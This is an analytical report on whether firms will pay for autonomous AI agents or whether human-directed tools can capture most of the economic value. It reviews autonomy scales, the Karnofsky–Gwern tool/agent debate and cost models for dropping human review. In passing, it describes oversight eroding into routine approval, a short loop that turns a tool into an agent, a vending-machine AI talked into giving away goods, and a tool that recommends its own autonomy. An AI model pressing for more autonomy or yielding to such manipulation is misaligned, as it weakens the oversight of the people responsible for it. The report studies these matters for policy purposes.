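# Market demand for autonomous AI, and whether tool-only AI can capture most of the economic value

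## The question and its terms

Autonomous AI is software that carries out a piece of work by itself, choosing and taking steps that a person otherwise would. Tool-only AI answers, drafts or calculates, and a person decides what to do with the result. Companies now sell both kinds, often built on the same model, and people who study the market disagree about where most of the economic value lies. Some expect firms to pay most for systems that work without supervision. Others think tools under human direction can deliver most of the gains, in which case doing without autonomy would sacrifice little economic value.

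The question matters because some researchers propose that developers build only bounded AI, meaning systems that cannot act independently. Governments and firms will find such a limit much easier to keep if they lose little economic value by keeping it.

### Capability, generality and autonomy

Capability is how well a system does a task, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does between one human decision and the next. A system can easily be high in one and low in another, though people often confuse the three.

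A protein-structure predictor such as AlphaFold takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a predicted three-dimensional shape. It does this extremely well, but it does nothing else and takes no action in the world. A plain chatbot covers a huge range of subjects but stops after every reply. A robotaxi does only one kind of work, but it constantly makes decisions in traffic with no driver to confirm them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates examples of these last two on scales from 0 to 5. It gives ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, a 3 for generality and a 2 for autonomy, and Waymo's driverless car a 2 for generality and a 4 for autonomy.

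A coding agent, which reads code, edits files and runs tests, has no fixed place on such a scale. Claude Code, made by the AI developer Anthropic, requires the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch on automatic approval, and the same model then works alone. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), autonomy is a property of a deployment and depends on the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and how the product is designed.

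Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same point with a thought experiment. They keep the agent's model, software and computer fixed, so its ability stays the same, and vary the user's role in a single request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An "operator" plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. An "observer" can only read the activity log or hit an emergency off-switch while the agent finds the literature, downloads data, runs the analysis and delivers a finished report. Between these two are three intermediate roles (collaborator, consultant and approver).

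Organisations have long separated what their staff can do from what they may do. An engineer may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply this practice to AI at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first assess what an agent can do, which sets the upper limit on what it may be permitted to do. They then decide what to permit, given the possible harm, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and who is accountable for them. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay on the lowest three of their five permission levels.

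Distinguishing capability, generality and autonomy matters when reading the evidence, because some of the best-known estimates combine them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares a "Tool World" of narrow assistive systems with an "Agent World" in which AI performs tasks autonomously, at least as well as people, and can replicate itself. All three properties increase from the first world to the second. The comparison omits a world in which highly capable, general AI only advises, which is the scenario a defender of tool-only AI would want to see.

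### From tool to unsupervised agent

Most AI products fit one of four levels of autonomy, and an office task shows how the levels differ. Suppose a manufacturer receives an invoice for steel brackets with a unit price slightly higher than the one on the purchase order.

*Tool-only AI in the strict reading* is the lowest rung. It returns answers, drafts or designs to a person, who decides and carries out every action. A clerk uploads the invoice, and the software extracts the amounts, flags the price and drafts a query to the supplier. The clerk then emails the query, types the entry into the ledger and makes the payment.

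*Tool-only AI in the loose reading* may also carry out steps, but only those a person has approved beforehand. Here the software shows the clerk a completed ledger entry and a payment to a named bank account, and executes both after the clerk clicks to approve them. The clerk types much less but still makes every decision.

A *supervised agent* carries out many steps by itself, but a person can interrupt it and reviews the result. It works through the day's invoices, writes to the bracket supplier, reads the reply, corrects the entry and queues the payments. The clerk can interrupt if something looks odd, and reviews the batch before the payments go out.

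An *unsupervised agent* acts without any person reviewing its actions, before or after they take effect. The software settles the price dispute and pays. The finance director sees a monthly total and couldn't tell from it that the firm had overpaid for brackets.

The boundaries blur in practice, mostly over what exactly the person approved. Agreeing to "settle the bracket account" is much less specific than agreeing to one transfer of one sum. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details. A blanket approval therefore belongs on the third rung, even if the product is marketed differently. Timing also matters, because if the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person is being notified and has no control over the action. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent,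 whose saved changes a programmer can reverse, with an agent that issues commands to an industrial chemical process.

Published scales cut the range in other places. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels by how far the model controls the running of the program:

- a "simple processor", whose output has no effect on what the program does next
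- a "router", which picks between paths that a programmer wrote
- a "tool call", in which the model chooses a function and its inputs
- a "multi-step agent", which decides whether to continue and what to do next
- a "fully autonomous agent", which writes new code and runs it

The Mitchell scale measures control over code, whereas the four-rung ladder measures human review, so a system can rank high on one and low on the other. A router that sends invoices to either "pay" or "hold" is near the bottom of the Mitchell scale, but it is on the top rung of the ladder if nobody reviews its choices. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs in a sealed test environment is at the top of the Mitchell scale, but it is a supervised agent on the ladder if a programmer can stop it and reads the result before using it.

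Such differences explain some surprising claims. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes the statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That can be true only under a demanding definition. As this report uses the term, an unsupervised agent need not be clever or general, so software that issues small refunds with nobody checking would qualify.

### What common measures of autonomy miss

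Engineers also use the word "tool" for software that an AI system can call, such as a web search, a calculator or a payment service, and this second meaning causes confusion. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) listed tool use in this sense among the features that make a system more "agentic" under existing definitions, and researchers still count tool calls because logs record them. The count is a poor measure of autonomy. A chatbot that looks up the weather has called a tool, but its user remains in charge of everything. Feng and colleagues describe the reverse case, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision.

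In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI researchers Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) concede that tool use is an "imperfect proxy for agency". They found that in one week of June, 21.9% of exchanges in ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational product, involved an outside tool, compared with 60.3% in Codex, its agentic product. If tool use were the measure, about two fifths of exchanges in Codex would not count as agentic. The kind of tool also matters. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes between tools that let an agent perceive, reason or act, and notes that a tool for submitting feedback is less consequential than one for trading cryptocurrency.

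"Human in the loop" is at least as ambiguous. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual division: a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and handles exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In the bracket example, these are the person who clicks to approve each payment, the clerk who watches the batch, and the director who reads a monthly total. A vendor could describe all three arrangements as having a human in the loop. Anthropic reports that 73% of its agents' tool calls appear to involve a human "in some way", which it treats as an upper bound, but the figure does not distinguish between these roles.

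A formal approval step does not guarantee control either. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction under which a person who must approve every output is part of the process, and provides no oversight if approval becomes routine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how users of agents face one prompt after another, stop reading closely and keep clicking. A loose tool can therefore gradually become more autonomous without anyone changing a setting.

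Careful review avoids the drift but adds a *verification cost*, the time and expertise needed to check that the AI's work is right. Checking an invoice may take seconds, while checking an intelligence assessment may take as long as the original work, because a reviewer can find an error only by already knowing the correct analysis or deriving it independently, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) observes of policing. Much of the economic case for autonomy rests on avoiding this cost.

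Usage studies distinguish between *automation*, handing a task to the AI, and *augmentation*, working on it with the AI. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations into five types and groups them under these two headings. Anthropic described augmentation in an earlier edition as covering conversations in which the user learns, iterates on a task or gets feedback. The division does not correspond to the ladder. Someone who asks a chatbot for a complete letter, reads it and posts it has automated the drafting with a strict tool. A high automation share therefore does not prove that people want AI to act unsupervised.

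### Three meanings of value

"Value" can mean what buyers pay, what buyers gain, or what the whole economy produces. Suppose processing a batch of invoices costs the manufacturer 100 without AI and 40 with it, including a software fee of 10. The vendor's revenue is 10, and the manufacturer gains 60. If a rival vendor forces the fee down to 5, spending on software halves and the manufacturer's gain rises to 65, even though the clerk's work has not changed.

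Revenue figures reflect what sellers can charge, which depends on competition as well as usefulness. They are often reported as a *run rate*, recent revenue scaled up to a year, which can be well above what a fast-growing company booked over the past twelve months.

The third meaning of economic value is what the whole economy produces, measured by gross domestic product. National output rises if the clerk spends the freed hours on other useful work, but the economy gains much less if those hours go unused, even though the firm has saved money. Johnston and colleagues also point to research in which large gains on single tasks only partly carried through to final output, because later steps still waited on people. Sytsma's comparison uses gross domestic product, so it isn't directly comparable to a software company's sales.

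Some sources use "value" differently. Anthropic's index defines the value of a task as the average hourly wage of American workers who do it, which came to $47.90 for tasks on its consumer service in February 2026. This figure describes the work people bring to the AI but doesn't measure how much the AI saved them.

### The share captured

The *share captured* is the gain from a restricted design divided by the gain from the best unrestricted design, both measured from the same starting point.

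In a hypothetical example, the total cost of a job, including labour, software, checking and mistakes, is 100 without AI, 40 with a tool, 15 with a supervised agent and 5 with an unsupervised one. The savings are 60, 85 and 95. The tool therefore captures 63% (60/95) of the unsupervised agent's savings, and the supervised agent captures 89% (85/95).

An advocate of agents can use the same figures to point out that moving from the tool to the unsupervised agent cuts the remaining cost from 40 to 5, a fall of almost 88%. Both descriptions are correct, but they use different starting points. The table shows how much the choice of starting point and a few other assumptions matter.

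| Assumption | Gain: tool | Gain: supervised agent | Gain: unsupervised agent | Tool's share | Supervised agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from no AI (cost 100) | 60 | 85 | 95 | 63% | 89% |
| Start from older software (cost 60) | 20 | 45 | 55 | 36% | 82% |
| Start from the tool itself (cost 40) | 0 | 25 | 35 | 0% | 71% |
| Start from no AI, plus one new job worth 30 | 60 | 100 | 120 | 50% | 83% |
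| Start from no AI, plus ten new jobs worth 30 each | 60 | 235 | 345 | 17% | 68% |
| Start from no AI, but unreviewed mistakes raise the unsupervised agent's cost to 25 | 60 | 85 | 75 | 71% | 100% |

The rows with new jobs allow for growth in the amount of work done. Suppose the manufacturer could recheck old invoices for overcharging and recover an average of 30 per recheck. At a cost of 40 per recheck, nobody would do it. At a cost of 15, each recheck yields a gain of 15, and at a cost of 5, a gain of 25. With ten such jobs for every original one, the tool's share falls to 17%, though the tool is as good as before. A study that holds the amount of work fixed leaves out this growth, and so overstates the value of tools wherever cheap labour would create a lot of new work.

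In the last row, the best unrestricted design is the supervised agent, because the unsupervised agent loses money on mistakes. A ban on unsupervised operation would therefore cost this firm nothing, while a rule that allowed only tools would still cost it 25 on every job.

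## Arguments that buyers will want agents, and arguments that tools suffice

The argument over tools and agents began as one about safety. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. He complained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) that the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI. Whether anyone would pay more for agents came up mainly in the replies.

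### Karnofsky's tool and the early replies

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. In his account, a tool and an agent both first use the available data to calculate which action would best serve a given aim. The tool then displays that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent executes it. Programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, so Karnofsky thought they could run even a very general AI in "tool mode", which is tool-only AI in the strict sense. He expected an AI in this mode to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, and he thought people should assume by default that such AI would work this way, because practically all existing software could.

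In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, disputed the view that software mostly advises people and leaves the action to them. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without input from the driver. Factory robots and high-frequency trading programs also act directly. He argued that people notice only the small part of software they interact with, and that designers who weigh the benefits of human advice against its drawbacks usually leave the human out.

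Yudkowsky's examples answer Karnofsky's claim about defaults, but they are a weaker guide to the market for general agents. Memory allocation is a narrow job that engineers can test millions of times, and one bad choice does almost no harm. The examples show demand for narrow systems that run unsupervised, but a firm that is happy with automatic fuel injection may still not want software to negotiate with its suppliers.

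Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a powerful tool's answers. The chess computer Deep Blue might recommend a pawn move after searching billions of move sequences, too many for a person to check. Nobody could confirm by reading a DNA sequence that the resulting protein would cure cancer. If users can't check an answer, requiring their approval adds delay and very little judgement. But people can often test an answer they don't understand. A laboratory can make the protein and try it, and solutions to some very hard mathematical problems are quick to check. A strict tool keeps most of its value in such cases.

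A commenter in the discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* listed self-driving cars, autopilots and pacemakers as cases where a machine that acts has an advantage in speed and capability. Another expected that the technology for a general tool could also be used to build a general agent, and that demand for agents would be no lower than before.

Karnofsky had anticipated something like this under the heading "race for power". He wrote that a programmer who released an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. He didn't deny that the incentive existed. He also allowed that operators could drop particular human checks on a tool's data gathering once experience showed that those steps worked as intended, which would gradually make the tool more autonomous.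 Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for being unworried, and that the tool-agent distinction was likely one of them, but he no longer believed they had such reasons.

### What Gwern claims about demand

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, makes the fullest argument against tools. It predicts that agents will beat tools commercially and will also become more intelligent than tools. Either prediction, the first about demand and the second about capability, could be true without the other.

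Gwern argues that buyers will want agents mainly because people are slow. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast software can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay, so better software can never make it more than twice as fast. As the software improves, the person takes up a growing share of the remaining time, so removing the person brings a larger gain.

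The formula also shows where the argument is weak, because *h* varies enormously. In another of Gwern's examples, a tool picks out promising drug compounds and doctors run the trials. The trials take years, so an afternoon spent reviewing the list hardly delays the drug. An unsupervised agent would have to wait for the same trials.

Human reviewers are also expensive and sometimes scarce, and a firm that drops them saves the cost of verification. Gwern reports that the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that the pressure is leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly checking them.

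Gwern then argues that competition removes the choice to keep people in charge. A trading firm might prefer to do so, but no high-frequency trader could stay profitable with many people between a signal and an order. The essay connects this to the losses at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose staff could not work out what was going wrong before the damage mounted. This competitive pressure is real, but its strength depends on the product. High-frequency trading depends almost entirely on speed, whereas an auditor's client is paying partly for a named person who will answer for the accounts, so a rival who removes that person is selling something less valuable. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption in places, but insists that the pressure will remain.

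The essay's simplest claim is that customers want results. People want directions only as a way to reach their destination, and they would rather get there without driving. This seems right for chores, but less obviously so when customers find out what they want by looking at options, as when remodeling a kitchen.

### Whether the person helps or gets in the way

Gwern also claims that people eventually make the results worse, and the best evidence for this is from chess. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that the program suggested. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that players came to contribute little beyond preparing openings.

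In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika build their case on the difference between most work and chess, where the rules are fixed and the program sees the whole board. They separate automation tools, such as dishwashers, which work without oversight, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which need a skilled user. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless to be useful, since it is meant to remove the need for the relevant skill, whereas a stethoscope misses a great deal and still helps the doctor.

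Autor and Manyika's main example is from aviation. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over, and the autopilot disengaged as designed. The startled crew, out of practice at flying by hand, stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight and leaves the flying to the pilot. Airlines have found that tail strikes and burst tyres are less common when pilots land with the display than when they use automatic landing.

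Gwern uses the same industry to argue the opposite, saying that human error now causes most airline accidents, so it is unclear whether a pilot makes a flight safer. Both sides agree that a person who only watches a machine loses the skill to correct it. Gwern would therefore remove the person, while Autor and Manyika would give the person something to do. Which is better depends on whether the machine can handle rare emergencies by itself. If it can't, supervised agents have a problem as much as unsupervised ones do, because a bored supervisor is a poor safeguard.

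Giving experts a good tool doesn't guarantee better results. Autor and Manyika cite an experiment in which radiologists did no better on average when they saw the predictions of an AI that outperformed two thirds of them, because they didn't know when to defer to it. They also cite a study of 2,133 difficult medical cases in which doctors who reviewed AI suggestions were right on 15 to 20% more cases than the AI alone. Autor and Manyika attribute the difference partly to design, since the AI in the radiology experiment could not discuss a case or take in the patient's history.

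Daron Acemoglu, Autor and Simon Johnson extend the argument in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skill more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that because modern AI doesn't follow fixed rules, it is less trustworthy than ordinary software when it acts alone but more valuable as a collaborator. One of their cautionary examples is an AI-powered vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations and stock live fish.

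Autor and Manyika repeat the claim that an automation tool must be nearly flawless, which is too strong as a general rule. They mention self-checkout lines and computerised airline phone agents as automation that doesn't outperform people, yet shops and airlines use both. A business will accept flawed automation if its mistakes do little damage or if customers bear the consequences. An unsupervised system's mistakes need to cost less than employing the person who would have caught them, which is easy to achieve for small refunds and very hard for bypass surgery. The rule also doesn't cover supervised agents, whose mistakes a reviewer can still correct.

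According to the Conversable Economist, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson worry that incentives and business habits favour AI that replaces workers. They don't predict that the market will choose collaborative tools. They say the US corporate tax code treats spending on machinery better than spending on training, and they want the government to push the other way. Their precedent is a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to raise the share of American hospitals with electronic health records from about 10% to nearly 100% within a decade. Such a push would be much less necessary if firms already preferred collaborative tools. Their argument is therefore good evidence that tools can create a lot of value, but not that buyers will choose them.

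### What Gwern claims about capability

The half of Gwern's essay on capability starts with a short proof that the best agent at least matches the best tool. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and just give an answer, and it does better when action helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless and enough time to benefit from its exploration.

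One argument for agents is that systems learn better when they choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a scale where "reject" turns into "accept". If it learns from randomly chosen points, it needs about 1/ε labels to locate the threshold to within a fraction ε of the scale. If it chooses each point itself, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. For a precision of 1%, that means roughly 7 labels instead of 100. This is a toy problem, and gains on real data are usually smaller.

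Choosing experiments matters even more when success is rare. A record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied it could not learn to grip. A system that tries its best guess and adjusts can improve. Gwern's best-known case is AlphaGo, the Go program, which first learned to predict moves from human games and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

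Systems can also control how they use computation. Attention, the central mechanism in current language models, concentrates processing on the relevant parts of an input. Other methods let a network compute longer on a hard question, or let one program search for a better design for another. Gwern treats all of these as forms of agency.

That is a very broad use of the word, and most of the capability argument depends on it. A program that picks its own training examples has taken no action in anyone's business. After AlphaGo has learned from self-play, its owner can use it strictly as a tool that suggests a move and waits. The argument is strong against the essay's target, a proposal to confine AI to prediction from fixed data. But tool-only AI as defined here restricts what happens after training, so a developer could use nearly all of these methods and still sell a tool. The exception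 is learning that requires action in the world, such as running laboratory experiments or trying out prices on real customers, which will be slower if a person must approve each trial.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, questions how much of AI's capability comes from agency. He describes a large language model as an "intelligence forklift". Developers spend nearly all of the computation (99.9%, by his estimate, for systems of the GPT-3.5 generation) on training it to predict text from static data, then add a thin layer that makes it a chatbot or a stock-trading agent. Training on that scale takes an enormous number of small updates, too many for a system that had to act and wait for a result each time. Barak still expects people to build useful agents, and he explicitly declines to claim that tools alone could deliver the same economic benefits.

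The 99.9% figure is out of date, since developers now put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving a reward. A training stage's share of computation also doesn't measure its usefulness, because a small final stage may supply the persistence that a long job needs. Still, Barak's account explains how general chatbots could become so capable while doing nothing between replies.

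### Bounded services and Aguirre's Tool AI

Some people who favour limits on AI would restrict its generality more than its autonomy. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) criticised the habit of picturing very capable AI as a single rational agent. It proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task and together cover what a general intelligence could do. One service might translate a contract, another might design a circuit, and others might develop new services. Gwern summarises the economic conclusion as narrow tools winning despite the benefits of agency. Customers usually want a particular job done, and a specialised system is easier to test on that job and often cheaper to run.

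This is a good reply to the claim that buyers need one general agent for everything. It is weaker support for tool-only AI, because a narrow service can still run unsupervised. Most real jobs also need several services in sequence. If a person carries the work from one to the next, the delays that Gwern describes return. If software does it, the whole system may be an unsupervised agent even though every part is narrow. Drexler wasn't denying that agents matter. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

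In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and to encourage what he calls Tool AI. He writes in the chapter *Engineering the future* that under such a limit "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefit. He argues that people have barely begun to use existing systems, and that many of the most impressive ones, in speech, images and scientific prediction, are narrow. He adds that physics and medicine already have experts who would make good use of better tools.

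Aguirre's category is much wider than tool-only AI on either reading. It includes an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but narrow, and it allows other systems some autonomy if the developer can guarantee limits on what they do. His claim is therefore about what would be lost by giving up the three properties in combination. A strict tool would give up more, and he doesn't estimate the loss for either strict tools or his own proposal. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and considers this a real loss. He accepts it because humanity can wait and collect most of the benefits later but may be unable to undo a disaster, and this reasoning would hold even if the loss were large.

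### Agents can be worth more without tools being worth little

Gwern's proof that an agent can match any tool, if it is sound, shows that agents have the higher ceiling, but not how much higher. If the best agent yields a gain of 100, the best tool could yield 99 or 1, and the proof would hold either way. Showing that tools capture little of the value requires knowing how much autonomy adds, which varies from task to task.

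Tools capture almost none of the value in high-frequency trading, because advice that arrives a second late is worthless. In drug discovery, a tool may capture nearly all the value that an agent could, because the speed of the work depends on patients and regulators. Driving falls in between, since a navigation app finds the quickest route but the driver still spends the whole trip driving. The overall share of value that tools can capture depends on how much money is in each kind of work, which general arguments about agents cannot establish.

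A firm can also win a market without creating much value. If two trading firms compete for the same profit of 10, and one becomes slightly faster by removing its human overseers, that firm may take the whole 10. The economy gains very little, because most of the money has only changed hands. Gwern's argument about rivals could therefore be entirely right about what firms will buy even if tools could have delivered most of the benefit to society.

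### A small remaining gain is still an incentive

Even if tools capture most of the value, companies would still have a reason to build agents. Aguirre puts the world's annual economic output at $100 trillion and says companies hope to capture a significant fraction of it by automating labour. Suppose, for illustration, that the best possible AI raised output by 10% and that tools captured 95% of the gain. The remaining 5% would be worth $500 billion a year.

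Thin profit margins have the same effect within a single firm. A company with sales of 100 and costs of 97 makes a profit of 3. If it saves 2 by dropping human review, its costs fall by only about 2%, but its profit rises by two thirds. If its competitors drop review first and cut their prices by 2, and the company matches their prices but keeps its reviewers, its profit falls to 1.

Aguirre believes that tools can deliver nearly everything people want but that the pressure to go further is immense, so he asks for legal caps on computation and strict liability for the most dangerous combination. The size of the extra profit from autonomy still matters to such a policy. A modest fine or insurance premium can outweigh a small gain, but if autonomy multiplies profits, firms will lobby against the rule or find a way around it.

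A rule that permits capable tools also leaves agents within easy reach. In Karnofsky's own description the two differ only in the last step, where one displays the action and the other executes it. With a language model the conversion takes a short program that works in a loop:

1. It gives the model a goal and asks for the next step.
2. It carries out the step, for example by running a command or sending a message.
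3. It adds the result to the model's input and asks again, until the model reports that it has finished.

The model that an agent runs in a loop can be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, which makes it hard to permit tools while preventing agents. Barak's forklift analogy, which looked like an argument for tools, adds to the difficulty. If nearly all the work goes into the non-agentic part, anyone who has that part has almost finished building an agent.

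Ordinary office work also pushes people toward agents. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described first writing a program that answers a question, then, once its answers were reliable, letting it act with as little human input as possible. Administrators do this because they have more work than time, not because they set out to build an agent. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool may recommend the change itself. If someone asks a capable tool for the cheapest realistic plan, that plan may well be to let the AI do the job, since the AI is one of the available resources.

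Building an agent is easier than building a good one. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes a 20-step job only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Running a mediocre model in a loop produces an agent that few firms would leave unsupervised, and the administrator also mentioned learning from "many errors". But every improvement in the tool's accuracy makes an agent built from it more useful. *LLMs as a planning overhang* similarly argues that language models that plan well speed up the arrival of strong agents, even if their developers meant them only as tools. It predicts that people will build the agents anyway because researchers love making things, a reason unrelated to profit.

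Developers have moved toward building agents. In 2023 a commenter in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like chatbots, but thought Gwern was ultimately winning because companies were turning them into agents as fast as they could. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the commercial explanation that agents make business sense and users want them. The rush to build agents is good evidence that developers expect to earn more from autonomy, but it doesn't show how much of the total value tools could have captured. Developers would behave in much the same way whether that share were 50% or 95%.

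## When a firm saves money by removing the human

A firm that drops human review saves the reviewer's time but accepts the mistakes the reviewer would have caught. Whether this saves money overall depends on how much checking costs, how reliable the AI is and how much damage an error does. Several recent economic models formalize this trade-off and help explain why the answer can be opposite for a short, routine job and a long, risky one.

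### The cost of delegating a job and checking it

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a job by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and pass the result on unchecked. Doing the job by hand costs *C_w*, mostly in the worker's time. Delegating it costs, on average:

*C_a* + *C_v*(*s*) + (1 − *p_a*) × φ(*s*) × *C_w*

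- *C_a* is the cost of running the AI, which the authors often set to zero.
- *s* is the effort the worker puts into checking, from 0 to 1, and *C_v*(*s*) is what that effort costs.
- *p_a* is the probability that the AI does the job correctly, so 1 − *p_a* is the probability of an error.
- φ(*s*) is the probability that checking with effort *s* exposes an error. It rises with effort, but each extra bit of effort adds less.
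- *C_w* appears at the end because a worker who finds an error does the job again by hand.

The worker gets the job right by hand with probability *p_w*, gains *b* from a success and loses *ℓ* from a failure. Finding an error is therefore worth (*b* + *ℓ*) × *p_w* − *C_w*, the expected gain from redoing the job by hand minus the cost of redoing it. Checking is worthwhile if this value, multiplied by the chance of an error and the chance of finding it, exceeds the cost of checking, *C_v*(*s*).

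Under these assumptions, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of jobs delegated, so the worker does best by delegating either all of them or none. A slightly better AI can therefore switch a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with heavier delegation, the switch becomes gradual, but the model still produces manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation.

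The worker's decision to delegate to the AI can hurt the employer. In the paper's plots, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. The worker is right 75% of the time. Suppose the effort of doing the job by hand costs the worker 2, and the worker can't spot the AI's errors at all. Delegating then benefits the worker once the AI is right more than about 61% of the time, but it benefits the employer only above about 73%. If the AI improves from 60% to 65%, the worker starts delegating and the employer loses an average of 2 per job. A firm can therefore lose its human review before any manager decides to remove it, so the spread of unreviewed work is weak evidence that the firm gains from it.

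Checking an AI's work can also take more than half as long as doing the work by hand. Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit their model to data with 38 cases read by one clinician, counting a reading as correct only if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using the AI. The AI alone was right in 36.8%. The clinician had an estimated 9% chance of catching an AI error, and checking took 62% as long as an unaided reading. Under the model, this clinician should work by hand, but one person's readings can't establish anything about medicine in general.

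### A rule for dropping review

A manager deciding whether to keep a reviewer can use a simpler version. Suppose a review costs *V* and catches a share *d* of errors. A caught error costs *R* to redo, a missed one costs *L*, and the AI is right with probability *p*. Without review, mistakes cost the firm (1 − *p*) × *L* per job on average. With review, the firm pays:

*V* + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × *R* + (1 − *d*) × *L*]

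Subtracting the first cost from the second shows that dropping review pays when:

*V* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × (*L* − *R*)

The right-hand side is the average benefit of a review, which is the chance of an error times the chance of catching it times the money saved by catching it.

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors, redoing a job costs $80, and a missed error costs $500. Review then saves money only if the AI is right less than about 94% of the time. If a missed error costs $5,000, that threshold rises to about 99.5%. The table shows the average cost per job in both cases, excluding the cost of running the AI. For comparison, assume that a person could do the job for $80 without mistakes.

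| AI is right | Reviewed, missed error costs $500 | Unreviewed, missed error costs $500 | Reviewed, missed error costs $5,000 | Unreviewed, missed error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $36 | $50 | $126 | $500 |
| 95% | $28 | $25 | $73 | $250 |
| 99% | $22 | $5 | $31 | $50 |
| 99.9% | $20 | $0.50 | $21 | $5 |

For the riskier job, the firm should keep doing the work by hand when the AI is 90% reliable, use AI with human review at 95% and 99%, and drop the review by 99.9%. Reviewed work always costs at least $20, the price of the review. With a nearly perfect AI, the firm saves about $60 of the original $80 if it keeps the reviewer and almost all $80 if it doesn't, so the reviewed design captures about 75% of the gain. That figure applies to a loose tool or a supervised agent. A strict tool would capture less, because a person would also have to carry out the action.

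Removing a reviewer is easier to justify if the reviewer is poor. If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, the AI accuracy above which removal saves money falls from 94% to 88%. Better checking software raises that threshold. If it cuts the cost of a review from $20 to $2, review is worth its cost until the AI is right 99.4% of the time, so firms that invest in such software will have less reason to do without people.

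The *L* in the rule is the firm's own loss. If an error does $5,000 of damage but customers bear 90% of it, the firm loses $500 and drops review at 94%. If the firm bore the whole loss, it would keep the reviewer up to 99.5%. Some of the demand for autonomy could therefore come from firms that impose costs on other people.

The firm also has to know *p*. To be 95% confident that an agent makes errors on fewer than 0.5% of jobs, it needs about 600 thoroughly checked jobs in a row without an error. A company that processes thousands of invoices a month can run that trial in days, but one that negotiates forty large contracts a year would need fifteen years, and would have replaced the model long before then. This favours removing people from frequent, repetitive work over infrequent work, even if an agent is equally reliable at both.

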